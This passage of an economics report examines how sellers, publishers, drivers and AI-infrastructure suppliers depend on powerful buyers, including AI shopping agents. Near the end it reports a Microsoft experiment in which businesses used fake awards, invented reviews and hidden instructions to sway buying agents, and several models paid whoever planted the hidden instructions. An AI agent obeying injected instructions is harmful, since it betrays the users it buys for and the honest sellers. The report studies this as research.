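A platform's owner can also compete with the businesses that sell on it. *Competing with Complementors* (2018) measured how often Amazon did so. In June 2013, Zhu and Liu checked one in every 200 products in four broad categories, including toys and electronics, and identified 163,853 that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. At that rate, it would start selling about one in six within five years.

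Amazon was more likely to start selling a product itself if the product sold well and had good reviews. It was less likely to if the outside seller already paid to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery, or spent a lot of effort answering customers' questions. The last result is surprising, because investing in one relationship usually leaves a supplier more exposed. Here, doing work that Amazon didn't want to take on seems to have protected the seller.

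Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon had started selling itself with similar ones it hadn't. Amazon's entry raised demand and lowered shipping costs, which was good for shoppers, but it discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the platform.

The study doesn't show whether Amazon used sellers' private data to choose products, because Amazon could have found many of the same products from its public sales rankings. Cutolo and colleagues report that Amazon employees looked at an outside seller's data on a popular car-trunk organiser, and that Amazon later introduced an organiser under its own brand. Amazon denied that its employees had examined data on that specific seller.

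Crawford, Courthoud and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace*, found little harm to sellers in Germany when Amazon began selling the same products. They had data on every sale in Amazon's home and kitchen department from July 2016 to May 2021. When Amazon began selling an established product that one outside merchant had introduced, outside merchants' total revenue from it did not measurably change over the next 40 weeks. Amazon typically sold only 3 to 7% as much as the outside merchants had been selling, and it stopped selling 40% of these products within the same period.

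Amazon supplied the data and paid the researchers for their time, though they report that it had no role in the analysis. A more specific weakness is that these estimates leave out products that Amazon entered early in their life. The researchers had good reason to exclude them, because demand for such products was probably already rising when Amazon entered, which would hide any harm. But the sellers of these products may also have the most to lose.

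The two studies partly agree on which products Amazon chooses to sell. Crawford and colleagues also found that Amazon tended to start selling fast-growing products, although the largest outside merchants chose even faster-growing ones. Competition from Amazon is probably a serious risk for sellers with one very successful product and a smaller risk for most others.

### Publishers and Google's AI Overviews

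Publishers have long let Google show extracts from their pages because it sends them readers. In May 2024, Google began giving American users AI Overviews, generated answers that appear above the ordinary links and draw on publishers' pages. Google is close to being a buyer here because it uses publishers' work as an input, but it pays most of them nothing.

The economists Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran a randomised experiment in early 2026 to measure how many readers publishers lose to Google's AI Overviews. They explained in ProMarket that they followed over 1,000 people for two weeks, using a browser extension that removed the overviews for some of them. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary links fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on adverts didn't change. According to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*,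 the participants all used Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect on phones could differ.

The 39.8% applies only to searches that produce an overview. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that 43% of American searches produced one by July 2026. If those searches would otherwise have led to as many clicks per search as the rest, overviews reduced total clicks from Google to other websites by about 17%.

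Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a smaller loss for Wikipedia. They compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and did the same with French. After AI overviews arrived in the United States, search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the other-language versions, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits fell by 12 to 14%. The data end in December 2024, when overviews were less common.

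Individual publishers have reported much larger losses, but it is harder to tell what caused them. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Two of those three years came before Google introduced AI Overviews. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that visits from people who went straight to news sites also fell after May 2024, which Google's summaries can't easily explain.

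### Why publishers stayed when they could leave

Until 2026, a site could keep its pages out of Google's AI overviews only by leaving Google Search or removing the text under its links, and both options meant giving up search traffic. Liu cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a display similar to the second option cut news publishers' traffic by 45%. In June 2026, Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content without a search penalty. On 31 August, Google gave every website worldwide a setting that does this.

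Almost no site seems to have used it. Liu looked at sites that already blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect text from websites, because these sites seemed most likely to leave. After a week, more than 99.5% of 14,871 such sites still appeared as sources in overviews. By mid-November, the share of blocking sites that never appeared as sources had not risen.

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu inferred its use from these citations. The method worked in the one case where an owner had announced using the setting. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search rankings, disappeared from the overviews while the setting was on.

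A publisher that withdraws from Google's overviews on its own may gain very little. Suppose that of every 1,000 people searching for a pancake recipe, 600 would click on a recipe site if there were no overview, but only 360 do when there is one. A single site can't bring back the other 240 by withdrawing, because Google can use another site's recipe, and the site that withdraws loses any clicks its citation brought. Recipe sites could recover those readers only if enough sites withdrew together.

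The right to leave could still help a publisher whose work is hard to replace, because the publisher can now threaten to withhold that work unless Google pays. Liu's data cover only eleven weeks and don't include payments, but Liu cites trade press reports that about a hundred publishers chosen by Google already receive money for work that its AI answers use.

### How dependent firms respond

*Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurship* (2024), a systematic review of 48 studies, describes three ways firms respond to depending on a platform. They adapt to the platform by making better use of its tools or finding a niche. They make their products harder to copy, for example with intellectual property. They also try to become more independent by selling elsewhere, building direct relationships with customers, finding other income or joining with other sellers.

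Adapting may raise a firm's profits, but it isn't one of Emerson's remedies for dependence. The review offers little evidence about which responses work best. Only 30 of the 48 studies were empirical, and 19 of those were purely qualitative.

*Power Dynamics in Transaction Platforms* follows one educational technology firm that relied on Google for a decade to find visitors and sell advertising. The firm first complied with Google's rules and later expanded to other platforms and sources of income. That order makes sense, since a new firm may not be able to afford to diversify. But a study of one survivor can't show how many firms tried the same thing and failed.

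Businesses have occasionally changed a platform's decisions by acting together. In 2018 AbeBooks, a bookselling site that Amazon owns, banned sellers in several countries over payment arrangements. Hundreds of other booksellers removed their listings in protest, and AbeBooks reversed the decision. Cutolo and Kenney note that these booksellers had other places to sell and a strong shared identity. A German group of YouTube creators had less success the following year, when Google agreed to discuss some of their complaints but refused to negotiate pay.

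### Selling through several platforms

For some firms, using more than one platform is easy. A shop can list the same goods on Amazon, eBay and Etsy at little cost, and a hotel can use several travel sites. But an app developer has to modify an iPhone app before it will run on Android, which can be expensive.

A second platform makes a seller less dependent on the first only if customers from the first would buy from the seller on the second. Suppose a shop earns $100,000 a year through Amazon and $20,000 through eBay. If Amazon removes the shop and a quarter of its Amazon customers buy from it on eBay instead, it loses $75,000. If none of them do, it loses $100,000. The $20,000 from eBay may keep the shop in business, but it doesn't reduce that loss. Korean restaurants depended on Yogiyo because few of its diners used other apps.

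Reviews make it harder for a seller to switch platforms, because a shop with 2,000 good reviews on Amazon may have none on eBay. Cutolo and Kenney cite a study in which one extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. A seller can also lose its ranking history while staying on the same platform. A shop that successfully appeals against a suspension may return to find that competitors have taken its place in the search results.

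Some platforms also restrict what firms do elsewhere. YouTube closed the accounts of video makers who used their videos to promote their streams on Twitch, a competing service. Travel sites have barred hotels from charging less on the hotels' own websites, which removes a reason to book directly. Hotels can respond by offering direct customers perks such as a free spa treatment or a better cancellation policy. Chilly's Bottles sells water bottles on Amazon but engraves names only on those ordered from its own site.

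These methods work best for firms that customers already know by name. Nike stopped selling directly through Amazon in 2019, after two years, and put more effort into its own website. An unknown shop that opens a website may have to buy adverts from Google or Facebook to bring in visitors, and so end up depending on another platform.

### Firms that platforms made possible

Some of these firms would not exist without a platform like Apple's, because they would have nothing to sell. Zhu and Liu report that developers had made more than 1.4 million apps for Apple's mobile devices by the end of 2014.

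The evidence is weaker for shops. Amazon had more than two million outside sellers in 2013, but some would have sold elsewhere, and others took customers from existing shops. Crawford and colleagues found that by the end of their study, products introduced since 2016 made up over 90% of revenue in the average department of Amazon's German marketplace. New products can succeed there, though many came from established firms or Amazon itself.

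A platform's closure gives better evidence of what it contributes. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research finding that visits to Spanish news sites fell after Google News closed in Spain. That research measured readership, not how many publishers existed only because of Google.

A platform can take back much of the benefit it provides. Suppose a video maker earns $50,000 a year from YouTube and could earn $35,000 in another job. YouTube keeps 45% of the advertising revenue, so the videos bring in about $91,000. YouTube could raise its share to about 61% before the video maker would earn more in the other job.

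### What European law requires

The European Union's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 gives sellers some basic protections. A platform must generally give them at least 15 days' notice before changing its terms. It must explain the main factors in its rankings, give reasons for suspending or removing a seller, and provide a way to complain. But the platform can still raise its fees, and 15 days isn't long for a shop that has already bought several months' stock.

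The Digital Markets Act imposes stricter rules, but only on the largest platforms. These platforms may not use sellers' private data to compete with them, rank their own products more favourably than similar ones from other firms, or stop firms from offering lower prices elsewhere. These rules would cover the alleged use of data in the car-trunk case and the travel sites' restrictions on hotels.

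BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes the 2019 regulation as dormant for most of its first six years. In November 2025 Italy's regulator ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace, to change its terms, and in January 2026 Booking.com changed its terms to meet a French regulator's deadline. Neither case shows that sellers now earn more or are less likely to lose their accounts, though better contracts may help them.

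Also in November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the reason was that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, a broader law on online services, had superseded it. But sellers on smaller platforms such as Refurbed don't get the stricter protections of the Digital Markets Act, and could lose their right to 15 days' notice. Göhsl (2026) notes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act also relies on the regulation to define services such as search engines, so lawmakers would have to amend the Act before repealing the regulation.

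## What changes when software does the buying

During the 2010s, Amazon handed much of its wholesale buying to software. Former employees have described how that worked.

### Hands off the Wheel

Amazon's vendor managers used to do its wholesale buying. The manager for Tide, for example, worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed, negotiated a price with Tide and placed the orders. In 2012, Amazon's senior leaders began to consider whether software could do this instead, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

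Forecasting was the first obstacle. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 popular products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. A team of machine-learning scientists tried one formula after another, using each to simulate the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had ordered. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon gave them to its vendor managers as advice.

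In 2015 the project took the name Hands off the Wheel, and vendor managers were supposed not to interfere with the system. Senior leaders set high targets for the share of decisions that employees should leave entirely to it. At first, a vendor manager could easily order more of a product if the brand was about to advertise it. Later, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, anyone who overrode the software had to justify doing so, and some changes needed a senior manager's approval.

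Amazon automated some negotiations too. Until about 2016, a brand that wanted to join one of Amazon's short "lightning deal" sales called its vendor manager. After that, the brand entered its offer in a portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy.

Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg that the software was "a better model". It probably was on average, but making overrides difficult makes its mistakes harder to correct. An employee who rightly increases an order gets little credit, because nobody sees the shortage that was avoided, while one who increases it wrongly has to explain the unsold goods. Most employees will therefore leave an order alone even when they doubt it.

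### The order halt of 2019

Amazon gave little explanation when it stopped sending orders to Nostalgic Warehouse and thousands of other vendors in March 2019. In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it said only that it regularly reviewed its relationships with sellers and might change them to improve selection, value and convenience.

Many orders soon resumed. Digiday's *Amazon walks back vendor purge as sellers look to reduce dependence* describes an email in which Amazon called the halt a "temporary pause" and gave vendors 60 days to join its Brand Registry, a programme for companies with the rights to a brand. After that, only members would receive automatic orders. Amazon directed vendors that didn't own a brand to its marketplace, and suggested that the pause was part of a campaign against counterfeit goods.

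In May 2019, Bloomberg's *Amazon Is Poised to Unleash a Long-Feared Purge of Small Suppliers* reported that Amazon planned to stop buying wholesale from most vendors that sold less than $10 million of goods a year on the site. Nostalgic Warehouse, at under $5 million, was well below that threshold. Amazon said any speculation about a large-scale reduction was incorrect.

Managers seem to have made the important choices. According to Bloomberg's sources, Amazon had begun discussions the previous autumn about which vendors to keep. Vendor managers could argue in writing for particular suppliers, but senior leaders made the final decision. They had a financial reason to prefer the marketplace, which reportedly had an operating profit margin of 10%, compared with 5% for Amazon's own retail business.

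The software made this policy easier to carry out because it could place or withhold orders without a vendor manager, and dropped vendors could move to the automated marketplace. None of the reports shows that software dropped thousands of suppliers without a human decision. The 105 orders that Amazon sent to Nostalgic Warehouse and cancelled, twice, are harder to explain as policy. A software error seems more likely, and no employee may have been in a position to catch it.

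### Working out the lowest price each seller will accept

Robinson's single employer pays everyone the same wage because it can't tell which workers would accept less. Software that records which offers each person accepts and refuses might identify them. The table shows how that would change the earlier example of a one-employer town.

| | One wage for everyone | The lowest wage each worker will accept |
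|---|---|---|
| Workers hired | 150 | 300 |
| Average hourly wage | $25 | about $25 |
| Workers' total gain over not working there, per hour | about $1,125 | $0 |
| Employer's hourly profit | $2,250 | about $4,500 |

The average wage stays the same only because the employer now also hires people who insist on more than $25. The average pay of the original 150 workers falls to about $17.50. Anyone looking only at average pay and employment would think the change was good for the town, but the employer would have taken the entire benefit.

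The law professor Veena Dubal argued in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that ride-hailing companies were already using data to pay people different amounts for much the same work. Dubal studied drivers in California, some of whom compared the job to gambling because they couldn't see how the company calculated their pay. Dubal thinks the practice breaks with the principle of equal pay for equal work and wants the law to ban it. The research relied largely on drivers' experiences, so it couldn't establish how the companies' software chose each offer.

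### What Uber drivers' records show

Uber sets both what the passenger pays and what the driver receives, so it is closer to a buyer that resells rides than to a marketplace that charges a commission. Until 2023 it kept a fixed share of each fare in the UK, most recently 25%. It then introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately with the place, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Estimating whether a driver will cancel is similar to estimating the lowest pay that driver will accept.

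*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines how pay changed, using Uber's records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The 258 drivers who took part obtained their own records from Uber under data protection law.

After adjusting for inflation, drivers' average hourly pay before costs such as fuel and insurance fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count the time drivers spent waiting for a trip, which Uber doesn't pay for. Without waiting time, pay fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91 an hour. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which could simply mean that more drivers were competing for trips.

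Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%. Uber took more than half of some fares and lost money on other trips. Its share tended to be larger on more expensive trips, which helps explain why it made more money per driver hour even though its average share hadn't changed.

Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. The drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. One might expect the opposite if Uber's software paid less to drivers who would accept any trip, though drivers who get better offers also have more reason to accept them.

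Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. The records show that pay became more unequal and, for most of these drivers, lower, but not that Uber based each driver's pay on the least that driver would take.

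Pay also became harder to predict. The researchers trained statistical models to predict pay from more than 60 features of each trip, such as its length and the time of day. Models trained on 2022 trips failed badly on trips from 2023, but models trained on 2023 trips did well on those from 2024. Drivers may learn the new pattern, but until they do, they will find it harder to tell whether another job would pay better.

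Drivers can recover some of the missing information by pooling their records. In the United States, organisers used a tool described in *FairFare* (2025) to collect data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. On average, passengers paid $24.71, and 30% of that went to fees. Drivers can use these figures in bargaining, though knowing the company's share doesn't by itself reduce it.

Competition is the main limit on individually set pay. A driver who can earn £18 an hour elsewhere, in an equally convenient job, won't accept £12 however much Uber knows about them. Software that estimates the lowest price each seller will accept is most valuable to a buyer whose sellers already have poor alternatives.

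### Stopping orders everywhere at once

When a company with 200 human buyers decides to drop its small suppliers, some of the buyers will delay, argue or make exceptions, and suppliers will hear rumours. Ordering software can apply a new rule to every supplier in the next round of orders. Amazon gave vendors no warning in March 2019, although a former Amazon vendor manager told Bloomberg that moving from wholesale to the marketplace took up to 120 days.

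When software does the buying, sales can shift without anyone deciding to drop a supplier. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI models chose between eight products in a category. When Google replaced a preview version of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, the model's purchases moved substantially between products, and its preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. If millions of people had been shopping with that model, this routine update could have cost some sellers much of their income.

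Companies could stop buying suddenly before software did the purchasing. Pullman's customers cancelled their orders in 1893, and any head office can freeze purchases with a memo. Software also makes mistakes easier to reverse, and Amazon restarted many orders within weeks. Automation makes the buyer faster and less likely to make exceptions, but a supplier with good alternatives can still sell elsewhere.

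### Losing the person to appeal to

A supplier can tell a human buyer things that aren't in the buyer's records, such as that a big advertising campaign is about to start or that a flood delayed a delivery. An ordering program can use this information only if someone has given it a way to. Bloomberg wrote of negotiating with Amazon's portal: "No small talk. No give and take."

The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from workers. In 2020, a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A human manager could have asked why they were absent. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) describe this case in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, along with a survey of platform workers in Texas by their organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third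 of those workers said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. That would be roughly one in seven of those surveyed, although people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part.

In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

A human contact isn't always an advantage. Some human buyers favour their friends or hold grudges, and a new supplier with no connections may do better with a program that treats everyone alike. A contact also needs the authority to change a decision. In 2019, Amazon's vendor managers could still plead for their suppliers, but someone else made the decisions.

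### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to protect the about 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Authorities can also apply this presumption on their own initiative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*.

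The directive also regulates the software that manages workers. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them, and may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can ask a human to review other significant decisions and can contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel to communicate with each other.

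Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) put these rules into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken their labour laws, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026).

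These rules could help Uber drivers but not a company like Nostalgic Warehouse, because they cover people who work through platforms rather than firms that sell goods. They also don't forbid platforms from using software to set each person's pay. The right to human review may change very few decisions if reviewers have to justify each one they reverse, as Amazon's vendor managers did.

### Suppliers that cost almost nothing to manage

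Human buyers can only deal with so many suppliers. Suppose a manager costs $150,000 a year and looks after 50 suppliers, so each supplier costs $3,000 a year to manage. A supplier that would bring in $2,000 a year isn't worth taking on. If software reduces the cost of managing each supplier to $50, the buyer can profitably take on that supplier and thousands like it. Many of them could replace each other, so the buyer depends less on each one. In Emerson's terms, each supplier has less power over the buyer.

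Uber is the clearest example because it can assign trips to a very large number of drivers without paying them to wait. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the British study spent more time waiting for trips than carrying passengers. One driver told the researchers that having every driver on the road at once cost Uber nothing.

Software can buy from firms that never agreed to be suppliers. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, began getting orders from strange email addresses. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders for its own customers. An experimental AI tool had generated Amazon's listings, which didn't always match the products, and people started to complain.

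The main argument on the other side is that a firm too small to interest a human buyer gains a customer it wouldn't otherwise have had. Burzio was happy with the extra customers at first. Having more suppliers also doesn't help a buyer that needs something only one of them makes. According to Bloomberg, Amazon planned in 2019 to concentrate its wholesale buying on brands such as Sony and Lego, which shoppers expect to find and which Amazon can't easily replace.

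### When many buyers use the same model

Retailers that share a purchasing program may all drop a supplier at once, and so may shoppers who use the same AI model. Allouah and colleagues asked three models to choose products for a typical person and found that some staplers, including one from Amazon's own brand, Amazon Basics, were never chosen. Human shoppers have more varied tastes, so a stapler that appeals to one person in twenty can still find buyers, but not if every shopper's agent picks the same two or three.

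The three models chose differently, however. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. A seller that does badly with one model may therefore do better with another. The instructions were also deliberately vague, and users who say what they want would probably get more varied results. The study didn't run the same test on people, who also tend to favor bestsellers.

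Models from different companies can share the same biases. All three models favoured products in the top row and products with an "Overall Pick" badge. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the badge raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. If a marketplace awards the badge and decides what goes in the top row, sellers will still depend on that marketplace when AI agents do the shopping.

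AI customers may crowd around the same sellers more than people do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated a 2011 experiment on people, using AI agents as both customers and expert sellers. The agents generally took part in the market more often than people had, but their trade was much more concentrated.

### An agent that buys for a quarter of a shop's customers

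*Fueling Concentration* (Agranat and Gal, 2025) argues that a popular purchasing agent could become a powerful buyer without buying anything for itself. When many people shop through the same agent, it can get better terms from sellers by threatening to take all their business elsewhere. Better terms attract more users, which makes the threat stronger. Smaller agents may be unable to keep up even if their technology is just as good.

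One example is an agent that represents 25% of the retailer Target's customers. That share is well below the level that usually raises concerns about dominance under competition law, but Target may still accept the agent's terms rather than risk losing so many sales. An agent can also combine its bargaining power across products. If it acts for 20% of people buying flashlights, 15% of those buying tomatoes and 10% of those buying mugs, it can bargain over all three with a shop that sells them.

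An agent's threat to take its users to another shop depends on how many of them would follow. Suppose a retailer makes $400 million a year before fixed costs, and an agent's 5 million users account for $100 million of that. If the agent could move all of them, the retailer would give up almost $100 million a year to keep them. If only a fifth would accept a different shop, the threat is worth $20 million a year, or $4 for each of the agent's 5 million users.

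Hardly anyone would change agents to save $4, but many people would switch to an agent that got the same discount from 50 retailers and so saved each user $200 a year. The argument therefore depends on the agent's ability to bargain across many shops and products.

The process could also stop if retailers offered the same discounts to users of smaller agents, or if the company behind the agent kept the savings as a commission. In either case, consumers would have little reason to join. Agranat and Gal worry that the second possibility would harm consumers. They acknowledge that consumers' agents could usefully counter the power of dominant sellers, much as Galbraith expected large retail chains to do.

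Regulators would find it hard to stop an agent from combining its users' bargaining power, because each user has just picked the agent that gets them the best deal, without any agreement with the others. Agranat and Gal still want regulators to keep any one agent from gathering too much buying power and to make it easier for new agents to enter the market. They think this will become much harder once a few agents dominate.

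### How AI agents behaved in a test market

Agranat and Gal's argument is theoretical, but experiments have tested some of the abilities such an agent would need. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. In one version, 100 customers wanted particular Mexican dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and 300 restaurants competed for their orders. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant that met every requirement at the lowest price.

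When the system gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for restaurants themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

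One reason may be that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. In many cases, answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a quick reply could matter more than a good price.

An agent that takes the first offer bargains poorly because it can't convincingly threaten to go elsewhere. In this market, sellers with fast software would have gained more than sellers with low prices, which is almost the opposite of what Agranat and Gal fear. But the experiment gave each customer a separate agent and didn't let the agents combine their bargaining power, so it didn't test the central claim. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and a company could tell its agent to wait for three offers.

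GPT-4.1 strongly preferred products at the top left in the imitation shop, but showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results in the Microsoft market. This may be because it had to choose straight from the page in the shop, while in the market it could talk to businesses first. Small design choices could therefore move a lot of sales from one supplier to another.

Some agents were also easy to trick. Businesses in the Microsoft experiment tried fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions telling the agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the businesses that used hidden instructions. Honest sellers would lose those sales even if their food was better and cheaper.

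### Software that helps the seller

Sellers can use AI too. In the imitation shop, Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model one seller's product details and its competitors' market shares, and asked it to rewrite the product description without inventing anything. The seller's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1.

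Most of the benefit came from a few rewrites. Three-quarters made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone case's share by almost 24 points. The gains came out of the shares of the other seven products on the page, so they might largely disappear if every seller did the same. Sellers might also have to start again whenever the buyer's model changed.

An assistant that answers shoppers' questions could do more than move sales between competitors, because it can help people find products that suit them. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites 2025 research in which sellers' AI shopping assistants increased sales and reduced returns. Cheap agents might also let a small supplier do work that used to require a sales department. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) says this is possible but notes that large firms have more data and can afford to run more agents.

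A buyer with a better negotiating agent may not get a better price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had AI models bargain over supplies, with each side keeping some information private. Doubling the product's retail price left more profit to divide. Weaker models then gave the buyer a larger share of it, while the most capable model divided it much as before. The paper concludes that using a more capable model as the buyer doesn't necessarily get the buyer more, because such models tend to reach balanced deals.

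Patience made a large difference to how the gains were split. In one version, a deal reached one round later was worth 90% as much to the buyer but only 40% as much to the seller. Buyers then got as much as 75.5% of the gains. Many dependent suppliers are in the impatient seller's position. A vendor that is running out of cash can't hold out for a better offer, however well its software negotiates.

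## How far suppliers and workers depend on AI companies' spending

AI companies buy enormous quantities of chips, computing capacity and human labour. People still make the biggest purchases, but the suppliers face the same problem as Amazon's vendors. Company filings give some idea of what each supplier would lose if a buyer left.

### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia is the largest maker of the chips that train and run AI models. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data centers. The largest cloud and internet companies, which Nvidia calls "hyperscale", accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

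In the quarter to 26 July 2026, the latest with detailed customer shares, one direct customer provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue. A year earlier, two customers had provided 23% and 16%. Over the first half of fiscal 2027, three customers provided 16%, 15% and 13%. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* warns that these figures don't show which of the three, if any, was the 16% customer in the July quarter.

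The figures show that some customers' orders change quickly. Accounting rules require Nvidia to disclose every customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, so at least two of the three customers must have fallen below 10% in the second quarter. One of those two had spent about $26.7 billion or more over the half-year, so it must have spent at least $17 billion in the first quarter and less than $9.6 billion in the second, a drop of more than 40%. Nvidia's total revenue still rose 18%.

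That drop could have happened without any AI company spending less, because many direct customers are firms that assemble servers for other companies. Nvidia's filing shows that sales to customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where many of these firms are based, rose from $12 billion to $27 billion between the two quarters, while sales to American customers fell slightly. A cloud company that used to buy its own chips may have let a Taiwanese assembler buy them instead. Hudson Labs notes that some indirect customers, which buy through firms like these, also account for 10% or more of Nvidia's revenue.

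### CoreWeave and Oracle

CoreWeave rents out data centers full of Nvidia's chips. Its prospectus showed that Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. CoreWeave has since signed other large customers, including OpenAI for up to $22.4 billion and Meta for up to $14.2 billion, according to a company release on Business Wire.

These contracts made CoreWeave's backlog, the work that customers have ordered but CoreWeave hasn't yet billed, less concentrated in a single customer. According to a summary of the *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, the largest customer's share of the backlog fell from about 85% at the start of 2025 to no more than 35% by the autumn. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlog reached $104.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that customers committed roughly another $25 billion soon afterwards.

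Having several customers protects CoreWeave if one of them fails or moves to a competitor. It protects less against a general fall in AI spending, because OpenAI and Meta both rent its capacity for AI.

The software company Oracle depends on a single customer for much of its planned growth. In late 2025, about $300 billion of its $523 billion backlog came from one contract with OpenAI, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion in September 2026. If the OpenAI contract was still the same size, it made up about 45% of that total.

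| Supplier | Largest customer's share | Share of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 16% | Revenue, counting direct customers only | Quarter to July 2026 |
| CoreWeave | About 35% at most | Backlog | Autumn 2025 |
| Oracle | About 57% | Backlog | Late 2025 |

The revenue and backlog figures aren't directly comparable. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business brought in $7.4 billion in its latest quarter, so the OpenAI contract is worth about ten years of that business's revenue at its current size. Oracle has to build the data centers before it can earn most of the money. Oracle reported that its investments exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026. It planned to invest about $70 billion more the following year, with about $40 billion coming from new debt and shares, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

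Oracle is in much the same position as a supplier that builds a plant for one buyer, except that its data centers may have other uses. Its managers say they can move AI capacity from one client to another within hours. A data center is therefore a much better asset to be left with than GT's sapphire factory, as long as another client wants the capacity.

### Following one dollar

Suppose an AI company pays a cloud provider a dollar for computing. The provider spends 60 cents of it on servers, and the firm that assembles the servers pays Nvidia 45 cents for chips. Nvidia's recent gross margin is about 75%, so it keeps about 34 cents to cover research, other overheads and profit. It spends the remaining 11 cents on making the chips and buying memory and other parts.

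The memory maker sells to Nvidia, Nvidia to the assembler, the assembler to the cloud provider, and the cloud provider to the AI company. If the AI company stops paying, all of them eventually lose sales, including firms that have never dealt with it.

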